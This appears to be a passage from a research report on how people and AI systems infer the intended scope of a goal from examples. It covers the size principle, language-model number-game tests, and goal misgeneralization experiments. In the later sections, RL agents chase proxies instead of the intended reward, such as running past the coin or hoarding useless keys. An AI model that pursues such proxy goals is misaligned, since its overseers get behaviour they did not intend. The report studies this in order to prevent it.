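The exclusions are a bigger worry. The first replication dropped a third of its 294 participants, mostly because their answers fit neither a narrow nor a broad reading of the word. It also dropped 21 people for picking objects outside the narrow category, a filter that could apply only to those who picked for themselves. But those 21 presumably had the broadest guesses, so excluding them should have made the effect smaller. The effect is therefore probably real and moderate in size. If an AI system were about as sensitive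 to the source of its examples as people are, labeling a dataset as hand-picked would change what it learned, though by less than the gap between the two kinds of sampling in the assistant's table.

### Teachers who choose helpful examples

Strong sampling assumes that someone picks examples at random, which good teachers don't do. Lewis and Frank describe an experiment in which Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) showed children one function of a toy. Children discovered fewer of its other functions when a knowledgeable teacher had demonstrated the first one than when the demonstration looked accidental. They apparently reasoned that a teacher who knew of other functions would have demonstrated those too.

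Teaching doesn't always make children explore less. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers played with a toy that had four functions. Instructions about one function led them to explore it more deeply, but they tried fewer other things only when a demonstration came before the instructions. Whether children infer that there is nothing else to find seems to depend on how the teacher presents the example, as well as on whether there is a teacher.

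Shafto and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a pair of equations. The teacher knows the true hypothesis $h$ and tends to choose data $d$ that would lead the learner to believe it:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto\big(P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

The learner knows this and uses the teacher's choice probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)=\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

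The number $\alpha$ sets how selective the teacher is. At zero, the teacher picks at random from the data that fit, and as $\alpha$ grows, the teacher increasingly favors the best examples. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. Each equation depends on the other's solution, so one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what the learner would conclude, update the teacher, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

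In the assistant example, suppose the developers will give only one demonstration of asking. A learner that assumes strong sampling assigns the intended rule a probability of 0.69 after seeing a deletion and 0.96 after seeing an email. A teacher with the intended rule in mind is therefore about 1.4 times as likely to show the email as any particular deletion. A learner that expects this treats a deletion as slightly better evidence for the deletion rule. After enough rounds of this reasoning, a learner that sees one deletion assigns 0.64 to the intended rule, 0.36 to the deletion rule and 0 to "ask before everything". A learner that sees one email is almost certain of the intended rule.

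So the learner can rule out the broad rule without any negative example. A teacher who meant "ask before everything" would have shown the assistant asking before something harmless, because no other rule fits that demonstration. This inference saves many demonstrations when developers choose them this way, but it is dangerous when they don't. With equal priors, the learner becomes nearly certain of the deletion rule after seeing a single deletion, since a careful teacher with a broader rule in mind would have picked a different example. A developer who meant a broader rule but recorded a deletion because it was easy would have taught the wrong goal.

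Shafto and colleagues tested the equations by having 73 students play a "rectangle game". Students in the teacher's role saw a rectangle on a board and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else guess where it was. The model predicts that teachers will place two inside points near opposite corners and outside points near the edge. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge.

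Students in the learner's role reasoned in a matching way. When they believed a teacher had placed two points inside a rectangle, they tended to draw the rectangle with those points in its corners, but students who had placed the points themselves didn't. The two groups also saw different points, so the belief about a teacher may not explain the whole difference.

Developers could place outside points near the edge, as the students did. For example, a demonstration of opening a document without asking rules out "ask before everything", but not "ask before any change to a file". Moving a file to a recycle bin without asking rules out both, because it is about as close to a permanent deletion as an easily reversible action gets.

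### Together or one at a time

All of this assumes that people narrow a word's meaning by reasoning about probabilities. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, proposed that people do it because they see several similar things side by side. When three green peppers are in a row, people easily notice a small detail they share, such as a dark patch near the stem, and then reject peppers that lack it. When the peppers appear separately, people remember only a general impression, which more things match.

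Three experiments with 58 adults tested this by repeating Xu and Tenenbaum's word-learning task. When the examples appeared together, people showed the familiar narrowing, extending the word to 48% of basic-level matches (such as other kinds of pepper) after one example and 11% after three. When the three examples appeared one at a time, for a second each, the result reversed, and people chose 31% of the matches after one example and 53% after three. Even six examples in sequence gave 52%, although the size principle predicts that six should narrow the meaning far more than three.

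People seldom see three Dalmatians at once outside the laboratory. If the narrowing happened only when examples were side by side, it would have little bearing on ordinary learning.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the studies also differed in trial order. Each adult did trials with one example and trials with three. Xu and Tenenbaum put the one-example trials first, while Spencer and colleagues put the three-example trials first in the experiments with sequential examples. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying order and timing, as well as whether they grouped trials by type and whether they reused words. The table gives the range of effect sizes. A positive number means that people generalized less after three examples than after one.

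| | Examples shown together | Examples shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One-example trials first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Three-example trials first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The narrowing was strong in all six experiments that began with the one-example trials, whatever the timing, but vanished or reversed in all six that began with the three-example trials. Most of the change was in the one-example trials, where people generalized much less if they had already done the three-example ones. Lewis and Frank think people carried the earlier examples over, so that a single pepper shown after three similar ones counted as a fourth.

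Spencer and colleagues' supplementary experiments fit this account, though the team interpreted the results differently. In these experiments, the examples appeared together but the three-example trials came first. After one example, people chose only 25% of the matches in one experiment and 16% in the other, compared with 48% before, which looks like an effect of order.

Lewis and Frank's explanation has a weakness. People tend to assume that different words mean different things, so a new word should have led them to start afresh, but changing the word made no difference to the results. Lewis and Frank suggest that people weren't paying much attention to the words, since nobody tested them on the words later. They also have only a speculative explanation for why the effect reversed, rather than vanished, when the examples came one at a time.

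Timing also matters a little. In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) reanalyzed the data from the 12 experiments using only each person's first block of trials, which no earlier trials could have influenced. People still generalized much more narrowly from three examples than from one. When the examples came one at a time, people generalized somewhat more broadly. The two effects didn't interact, and the effect of number was more than four times as large in log-odds. In the second block, neither number nor timing mattered, because people chose narrow meanings regardless.

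This is the best evidence that the narrowing is real, because it removes the problem of order, but it doesn't show that people compute probabilities over hypotheses. In Caplan's model, the learner builds a single meaning from an object's features and revises it only when necessary. Several similar objects seen at once reinforce the features they share, which narrows the meaning. When the objects come in sequence, the first sets the meaning and the later ones barely change it. The model therefore predicts that both the number of examples and their timing matter, while the standard Bayesian model doesn't account for timing.

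Carry-over is the more worrying possibility for training data. People who had seen a run of near-identical examples kept generalizing narrowly when a new trial began, even when the word was new. If a learner did the same, starting with a long run of deletions could also narrow what it learned from the next lesson.

### Does knowing more categories help?

The Bayesian model also predicts that children will generalize words differently as they learn more categories. A child who doesn't distinguish Labradors from other dogs can't conclude that a word means only Labradors. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, simulated 1,000 children by removing categories one at a time from an adult's set. The more categories a simulated child knew, the more it narrowed a word's meaning after three examples.

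Jenkins and colleagues found the opposite in real children. They repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's third experiment with 41 children and asked the parents which of the categories their children knew. Among children who knew fewer categories, acceptance of basic-level matches fell from 26% after one toy to 0% after three. Children who knew more showed no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers put ribbons on two of the three toys, in case some children had mistaken them for the same toy. Acceptance still fell among children who knew fewer categories, from 26% to 6%. Among those who knew more, it went from 25% to 35%, which is not a reliable increase but shows no sign of narrowing.

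This is a problem for the model, because adults know more categories than any of these children and do show the effect. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the effect may be strong early on, fade as children learn more categories and return by adulthood. They think a version of the Bayesian model that also included children's knowledge of word forms might explain that pattern.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Splitting 41 children by both knowledge and condition leaves about ten in each group. The second experiment reused the one-toy results from the first, so it was only partly independent. The researchers also didn't teach anyone new categories, so the children who knew more may have differed in other ways, though apparently not in age. The result is a reason to doubt that knowing more categories always makes a learner more sensitive to repeated examples, but a larger study would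 be needed to establish that it makes children less sensitive.

### How much three examples should count

The finding that people generalize more narrowly from three examples than from one has survived these challenges, and people seem to care who picked the examples. There is less support for the exponent in the size principle, which makes each further example count as much as the last. None of these studies showed people six examples together, and the six that Spencer and colleagues showed in sequence had no more effect than three.

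Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, in a later paper also titled *Learning Words in Space and Time*, compared the Bayesian model with a simulation of interacting groups of neurons on the three experiments by Spencer and colleagues. The neural model fit all three better, even after a penalty for having 19 adjustable parameters, compared with the Bayesian model's two. For the six-example experiment, the Bayesian model predicted so much narrowing that it fit worse than assuming a 50% chance of every choice. But these experiments changed trial order along with timing, so the neural model may fit better partly because it reproduces an effect of order as if it were an effect of timing.

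They also tried a version of the Bayesian model in which category size counts only once, however many examples there are. They call this weak sampling, though smaller categories still get an advantage, which they don't under Shafto and colleagues' use of the term. This version fit the experiments with one and three examples worse than the version with the exponent did. So three examples seem to count for more than one, but six may not count for much more than three.

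This makes a large difference to what the assistant concludes. If size counted only once, the probability of the intended rule would be 0.69 after three deletions, the same as after one. With the full exponent, it falls to 0.14. If a learner generalized like the people in these studies, its answer after three deletions would probably lie between those figures, and after ten it would be unwise to trust the formula's odds of 100,000 to 1.

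## Do AI systems read the spread of examples as people do?

Developers can give an AI system examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, which leaves its network unchanged. Or they can fine-tune it on the examples, which adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections. The tests of the suspicious-coincidence effect described here all used prompts. Developers usually give an assistant its goals by updating its weights, and the main reason to expect that an AI system trained this way would read examples differently from people is a theoretical argument.

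### The number game and the city game

In the number game, a computer program produces a few whole numbers from 1 to 100 by an unknown rule, and the player judges whether it would also produce certain others. Suppose it produces 93, 43, 83 and 53. All four are odd and end in 3. The range has 50 odd numbers but only 10 that end in 3, so under the size principle each example multiplies the odds in favor of the narrower rule over the broader one by five, and all four together multiply them by 625.

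Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave this game to five language models. They took 146 sets of one to four numbers from an earlier study of 606 people, keeping only sets that fit at least two of 33 rules. They also built a city game with 181 sets drawn from 500 prominent cities and 18 properties, such as being in Europe or having an NFL team. They had no human answers for the city game.

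The researchers tried three prompts. In the plain one, they listed the examples and asked the model for a yes or no about one more item. In the second, they added a few solved cases whose answers named a rule, to encourage the model to reason the same way. In the third, they spelled out the properties of every example and of the new item, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2.

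They then compared each model's answers with every rule that fit the examples, using a score that is high only if the model accepts most of what a rule covers and little else. A learner that narrows as people do should match the smallest rule better as it sees more examples, and people's answers did. With the plain prompt, the models' answers mostly did not, and they usually matched the smallest rule no better than answering randomly or always answering yes would. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

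The table shows how often each learner said yes.

| | Numbers: plain | Numbers: solved cases | Numbers: properties | Cities: plain | Cities: solved cases | Cities: properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% | 76% | 98% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% | 40% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% | 56% | 44% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% | 85% | 21% | 30% |
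| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% | 42% | 51% | 6% |

People said yes to 24% of the numbers. The Bayesian model said yes to 12% of the numbers and 23% of the cities.

Llama-3-8B's 85%, the most striking figure, isn't typical. GPT-3.5 accepted so few numbers that it barely generalized, and GPT-4o accepted far too many cities but not too many numbers. The models failed to narrow their generalizations, but they didn't all generalize too broadly.

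Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure either. GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 when asked directly whether numbers had the properties in question, but it made little use of this knowledge with the plain prompt. When the prompt spelled out the properties, GPT-4o came close to human behavior in the number game. Solved cases had a similar effect. The other models' results were less consistent, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

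Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that language models can show the effect if they have the candidate rules in context. That is plausible, but the third prompt does more than supply candidates. It lists only the properties that the researchers used for scoring, out of all the properties a number has. For the assistant that should ask before hard-to-undo actions, the equivalent would be labeling each demonstration "deletes data, hard to undo, changes a file", which reveals much of what the assistant was supposed to work out.

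The test is also flawed because the researchers made the larger city sets by adding cities to smaller ones, and a new city often contradicts some of the possible rules. A learner that only eliminates contradicted rules would therefore also tend to move toward the narrowest one, which it wouldn't do when shown three near-identical Dalmatians. This makes GPT-4o's success less impressive and the failures with the plain prompt worse, since elimination alone should have helped.

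### Newer models

All five of those models date from 2023 or 2024, and there is less evidence on later ones. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It made the opposite mistake from Llama-3-8B. After a single example, o1-mini accepted hardly anything except that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and ones that shared a rule with it. With three or four examples, o1-mini found the rules too.

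Bazigaran and Sohn measured how far the answers were from several versions of the Bayesian model, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The candidate concepts included every unbroken range, such as 20 to 30, and rules such as "even".

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard setting | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, tuned to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
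| Ignores the size of concepts | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Picks the concept that makes the examples most probable | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version ignores priors and always picks the smallest concept that fits, which after one example is just that number. It described o1-mini best, though still loosely, and people worst. By this measure, o1-mini was more sensitive than people to the size of a concept. An assistant like this would learn almost nothing from one demonstration of asking before a deletion, and would need several different ones before it generalized.

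The human column gives little support to the size principle, because a model that ignores size described people about as well as the full model did. People's answers in this game therefore seem to depend more on their priors, and on averaging over several concepts, than on how small each concept is.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which includes more recent models, compares 50 language models with people on 258 psychology experiments. In one number-game trial, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether 41 was likely to come next. Two of 11 people answered yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that every number so far was odd.

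Wu and colleagues think people hedge between "odd" and "somewhere in the teens to thirties". The size principle supports some caution about 41. There are 25 numbers from 15 to 39 and 50 odd numbers, so three examples favor that range over the odd rule by 8 to 1, before priors. The models may have answered as they did because they ignore size, or because ranges were never among their candidates. Bazigaran and Sohn's results weakly support the second explanation, because the full model fit o1-mini best when ranges had zero prior probability.

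Wu and colleagues picked this single trial to illustrate severe mismatches, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur. Ten runs of one model also aren't equivalent to ten people, because repeated answers from Claude Opus varied only about 10% as much as answers from different people across the experiments.

### What imitation training leaves out

*Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) argues that a missing example is informative only to a learner that models where its examples come from. The study used an artificial language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in the first order and never in the second, and nothing indicated that the second was wrong.

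They gave the sentences to two statistical models. The first estimated how often each verb occurs in each word order, so it treated the absence of a combination as a sign that it was ungrammatical. The second learned only to label sentences as right or wrong. It had no label for the missing combination, so it relied on the verb and the word order separately. It accepted the combination because each was usually right in the labeled sentences.

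Whether people rejected the missing combination depended on how the researchers presented the task. Those who learned from an adult who always spoke correctly and a child who never did tended to reject it. Those who judged each sentence and then got feedback tended to accept it, although all 22 participants had the same sentences and the same information about which were correct. A later paper, *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, also found that adults treat absence as evidence only when the way the sentences were produced warrants it.

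Supervised fine-tuning looks more like the labeling task. What follows is an argument from the form of the training objective rather than an experimental result. Let $s$ be a situation, $a$ the demonstrated action, and $h$ a rule about when to ask. The probability of a demonstration under the rule has two factors:

$$p(s,a\mid h)=p(s\mid h)\;p(a\mid s,h)$$

The first factor is the probability that this situation would turn up in the dataset, and the second is the probability of the action once it has. Under strong sampling, the first factor is $1/|h|$ for demonstrations of asking, which is where the size principle comes from. But imitation training usually scores a policy $\pi$ only on the actions:

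$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The first factor is missing. After three demonstrations of asking before a deletion, the rules "ask before deletions", "ask if hard to undo" and "ask before everything" all predict every action perfectly, so each has a loss of zero. Three hundred more such demonstrations would leave all three losses at zero and, as under weak sampling, wouldn't favor any of the rules over the others.

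A learner that only fits actions has an advantage when a developer records deletions just because they are easy to capture, since it won't infer anything from that choice.

The argument implies only that the objective doesn't determine which of the three rules a fine-tuned assistant learns, so something else must. It doesn't predict that the assistant will ask before every action. The loss also takes time to reach zero. While the network is still learning, each extra deletion example strengthens its response to whatever deletions have in common, and that could make the learned rule narrower for reasons unrelated to the size principle.

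### Learners that also predict the examples

The first factor applies again if the learner has to predict the situations as well as the actions. Language models do something like this in pre-training, when they learn to predict each successive piece of a text. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimizing this prediction loss amounts to minimizing both the errors and the complexity of whatever the model learns from its context. A broad rule that spreads its predictions over many cases that never occur should then do worse than a narrow one.

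Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch. In one experiment, the training sequences came from two families of grammars. The complex family builds strings from the letter pairs *ab*, *ba*, *aa* and *bb*, with frequencies that differ from grammar to grammar. The simple family uses only *ab* and *ba*. When a new sequence contained only *ab* and *ba*, the network's predictions closely matched the simple family, even though the complex family could also explain the sequence. The network had in effect treated the absence of *aa* and *bb* as evidence for the simple family.

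How fast should that evidence build up? If the two families start with equal probability and every mix of frequencies is equally likely, the odds in favor of the simple family after $n$ pairs are

$$\frac{(n+2)(n+3)}{6}$$

That gives odds of 2 to 1 after one pair, 5 to 1 after three and 26 to 1 after ten. If the learner knew that the complex family used all four pairs equally often, the odds would be $2^n$, or about 1,000 to 1 after ten. The odds grow more slowly here because *aa* and *bb* might just be rare, as emails and purchases might be for the assistant.

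The preference for the simpler family also depended on earlier training. In parallel experiments, the next symbol in a sequence depended either on the last symbol alone or on the last two or three. Networks trained on both kinds of sequence used the simpler pattern when it was enough, while networks trained only on the complex kind applied the complex pattern even to simple sequences. By analogy, a model can infer the right scope only if its training has made that scope one of its candidate interpretations.

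Pre-training exposes language models to far more than two families, and they do pick up categories from lists. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave five small models four members of a category, such as birds or prime numbers, and found that other members became more probable as the next word. They could largely predict the change inside the network by averaging the model's representations of the four words and applying one fixed set of weights, which amplifies features that are often useful for finding what words have in common. The same weights worked for categories not used to estimate them.

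If this account is right, extra examples probably don't strengthen a model's preference for narrow categories in the way the exponent in the size principle predicts, because the average of three near-identical examples is almost the same as any one of them. But Lepori and colleagues always used four examples and didn't compare narrow categories with broader ones that contain them. The order of the examples also mattered a good deal in their models, and averaging can't explain that.

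The form of the question may also matter. Lepori and colleagues measured which word the models would produce next, while Padmanabhan and colleagues asked for a yes or no, which is closer to labeling. If language models resemble Hsu and Griffiths' participants, the same model might generalize more narrowly when it continues a list than when it judges whether a new item belongs. An experiment could check this by asking one model both kinds of question about the same examples.

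### What settles the scope instead

When several rules fit the examples equally well, the learner's own biases determine which one it learns, as with the maze agent that went for the yellow gem instead of the red line. Researchers can measure these biases by giving a model ambiguous demonstrations and testing it on cases where the rules lead to different behavior.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with examples that fit more than one rule. A typical prompt contained 16 reviews, with positive movie reviews labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labeled 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. Both versions mostly labeled a positive restaurant review 1, which matches sentiment rather than topic. They also tended to use sentiment when the alternative was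 the review's length or punctuation.

When comparing two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow cues such as shared words, while the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions relied on meaning. The demonstrations were equally ambiguous for both, so the difference came from their earlier training. A set of deletion demonstrations might likewise teach one model to respond to irreversibility and another to the word "delete".

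These preferences can persist even when demonstrations contradict them. On average, the instruction-trained version followed the less natural feature in 30.5% of the test cases. Adding demonstrations that fit only that feature raised the figure to 51.6%, which is about chance. A learner that discards contradicted rules would have settled on that feature after seeing those demonstrations. Written explanations of each label raised the figure to 64.3%.

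Another such preference is for simpler rules. Deora and colleagues showed GPT-4 strings of zeros and ones with labels that fit two rules: copy the first digit, or take the majority of three other digits. Each rule labels half of all possible strings 1, so the size principle favors neither. GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler first-digit rule when the examples fit both, but switched toward the majority rule when they fit only that one.

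These are old models, and newer ones may have different preferences. But people also prefer some features over others. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used sentences in which either of two features could explain the labels. When people saw one example of each label and weren't told which feature mattered, they mostly guessed at chance. But they were right every time when the feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. Negation apparently stood out to people but not to the models.

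As the number of examples rose to 20, the best of those models, which was trained on human feedback, identified the right feature more accurately than people did. It still did worse than an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples rule out the wrong feature.

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary language models on prompts whose early examples were ambiguous and whose later ones showed which feature was right. These models became much more accurate on new tasks with different features, and overtook the models trained on human feedback. Fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts did not have this effect. So developers may be able to train a model to infer what ambiguous demonstrations mean, as well as training it on the demonstrations themselves. However, the two features in these tasks varied independently, so further examples soon contradicted the wrong one, whereas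 more demonstrations of asking would not contradict "ask before everything".

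## How many distinguishing examples does an agent need to learn the intended goal?

A learner's biases decide which goal it adopts only while the examples fit several goals. Developers can rule out an unintended goal by adding distinguishing examples, in which that goal and the intended one require different behavior. One such example would be enough for a learner that discards every goal an example contradicts. But most AI training rewards a system for its average performance, which can be high even if the system gets a rare kind of case wrong every time.

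When researchers mixed distinguishing examples into training at random, simple game-playing agents needed them in somewhere between 1% and 10% of levels to learn the intended goal. The agents needed far fewer when a program searched for useful levels and replayed them.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

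A program generated new terrain and enemies for each training level, but this variety did not separate "get the coin" from "go right" or "go to the wall". To find out which of these the agent had learned, the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies, one in the agent's actions and another in its estimates of future reward.

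Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and randomizing more levels helped further. They did not test percentages between zero and 2%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. Later experiments found that other agents needed more distinguishing examples than the coin experiment's 2% result suggests.

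### When the evidence is there but counts for little

The coin's position gave the agents no evidence against "go right". In other cases, the agent learns the proxy even though the training data contains evidence against it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in their own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

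*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case. An agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster caught it. If it was carrying a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. The best strategy was to collect shields while there were monsters and apples once the monsters were gone.

The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept favoring shields over apples. An agent trained on 100-step games encountered enough monster-free situations to behave almost exactly like one trained on 200 steps. Shah and colleagues point out that the 25-step agent had the information it needed, since it had earned points for apples and never for a shield. But preferring shields lowered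 its score very little in short games, so training did little to correct the preference.

### Why training can tolerate a rare failure

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this into a theorem. To do so, they put a number on how much the proxy costs in a distinguishing level. For a constant $C$, a level $\theta$ is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy $\pi$ that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than $C$:

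$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C$$

Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in the other 99%. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss over all levels is at most $0.01\times 1=0.01$.

Training never finds the exact best policy. If it stops at a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.01, that policy could be the one that pursues the proxy (their Theorem 1). In general, the agent can end up with the wrong goal whenever the share of distinguishing levels, $\alpha$, is at most $\varepsilon$.

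The same policy can do badly once the mix of levels changes. If half of the deployment levels are distinguishing and following the proxy causes a loss of more than 0.8 in each, the average loss is more than 0.4. The theorem shows only that training permits this outcome. Its probability depends on the learner's biases, which the theorem does not cover.

A proxy's average loss across training is the share of distinguishing levels multiplied by its average loss in those levels. This helps explain the shield-collecting agent's behavior. Situations that counted against its proxy did come up in training, but they were rare and the proxy lost little in them.

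Suppose developers use rewards on 10,000 tasks to train the assistant that should ask before hard-to-undo actions. In 100 of those tasks, it needs to ask even though no warning box appears. If it learns only to respond to the box, it loses at most 0.01 reward on average. Adding 10,000 tasks in which following the box is correct halves that maximum to 0.005, which makes the mistake easier to overlook. The Bayesian learner also did worse with more of the same demonstrations, but because it treated the repetition as evidence, whereas here the extra tasks only make the useful ones a smaller share of the training.

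### How large a share random training needed

To test the theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games in which a mouse is supposed to collect cheese or open chests. They trained agents on random mixtures of mazes, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 0% to 100% and including several values between 0.001% and 10%. They then tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of distinguishing mazes an agent met in one training run, assuming a new maze every 128 steps.

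| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing mazes | Share needed | Number at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top-left corner | Cheese is elsewhere | about 10% | 160,000 |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish are apart | about 1% | 16,000 |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | about 10% | 310,000 |

Below these shares, the agents scored lower on distinguishing mazes. They still did well in ordinary mazes and were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the game.

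The numbers are large because these agents learn everything from scratch, including how to walk around a wall. They aren't estimates of how many demonstrations a developer would need to fine-tune a language model. But even a large number of distinguishing examples can be too few if they make up a small share of the training. In the first game, when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, the mouse met the cheese away from the corner in about 16,000 mazes and still tended to head for the corner.

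It is less clear whether the share of distinguishing examples matters apart from their number. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the share at 0.1% and trained for longer. After the usual 200 million steps, the mouse had met about 1,600 distinguishing mazes and still pursued the dish. With more training, it gradually stopped. By 1.5 billion steps, it would have met about 12,000, not far from the number in a normal run at 1%. So the number of distinguishing examples explains this result about as well as the share does.

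At lower shares of distinguishing mazes, even 1.5 billion training steps helped less than most of the methods that search for useful mazes. But at 0.01%, a run of that length includes only about 1,200 distinguishing mazes, so this result also leaves open whether their number or their share matters. To settle that, an experiment would need to hold the number of distinguishing mazes fixed and vary the number of ordinary ones. For now, a developer with a fixed training budget can treat number and share as the same, since every ordinary example takes the place of a distinguishing one.

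The share needed also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn about. When they encoded both positions once, random training was fairly robust even at small shares. Random training was significantly more likely to fail with more copies of the dish's position. An assistant might likewise need more distinguishing examples to overcome a bright warning box than a faint one.

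That makes it hard to apply a figure like 2% from CoinRun to other environments. CoinRun differs from the mazes in its graphics, layout and proxy goal. An agent running to the right may also bump into a misplaced coin fairly often and learn that it gives reward, while a mouse heading for a corner can easily miss cheese elsewhere in the maze.

### Looking for the levels where the agent does worst

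If averages hide rare failures, one remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. *Regret* measures this as the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent's policy gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

If the best route to the cheese would earn 0.98 and the mouse sits in the corner earning nothing, its regret is 0.98. If walls seal off the cheese, the mouse's regret is zero, because no policy could do better.

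The sealed-off maze is the reason to select levels by regret instead of by low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected mazes by low reward in the first game, in most cases about 80% of them were impossible to solve. The mice learned little from these mazes and did badly even in ordinary ones.

*Minimax expected regret* is the objective of making the worst-case regret as small as possible:

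$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

An adversary, a program that competes with the agent, chooses the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ that gives the agent the most regret. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary can train it entirely on mazes with cheese outside the corner, which previously made up 1% of levels and barely affected the average.

By Theorem 2, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This holds because a policy that can see the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture the adversary could choose, including the deployment mixture.

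The guarantee holds only if the adversary can choose any level that might come up in deployment. It also weakens when the agent can't see everything relevant about its situation. For example, if an assistant can't tell whether a file has a backup, no policy can be right in both cases.

Neither the theorem nor the training method requires anyone to know the proxy in advance. This is an advantage over methods that compute a small set of demonstrations to rule out rival goals, because those methods need someone to list the rival goals first.

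### How the adversary finds and replays levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate this objective. In the first, *robust prioritized level replay*, the adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the ordinary random mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds, the agent trains on stored levels and the adversary updates their regret estimates. A distinguishing maze drawn only once can therefore be replayed many times, until the agent learns to handle it.

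The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels that the agent has just trained on. In the main experiments, each edited maze had 12 random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, but the cheese never moved. The edits could therefore produce similar versions of a distinguishing maze, but couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

Both methods have to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward in a level. A practical estimate uses the highest reward the agent has earned in that level. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact best reward, because the mazes were small enough to solve with a search program.

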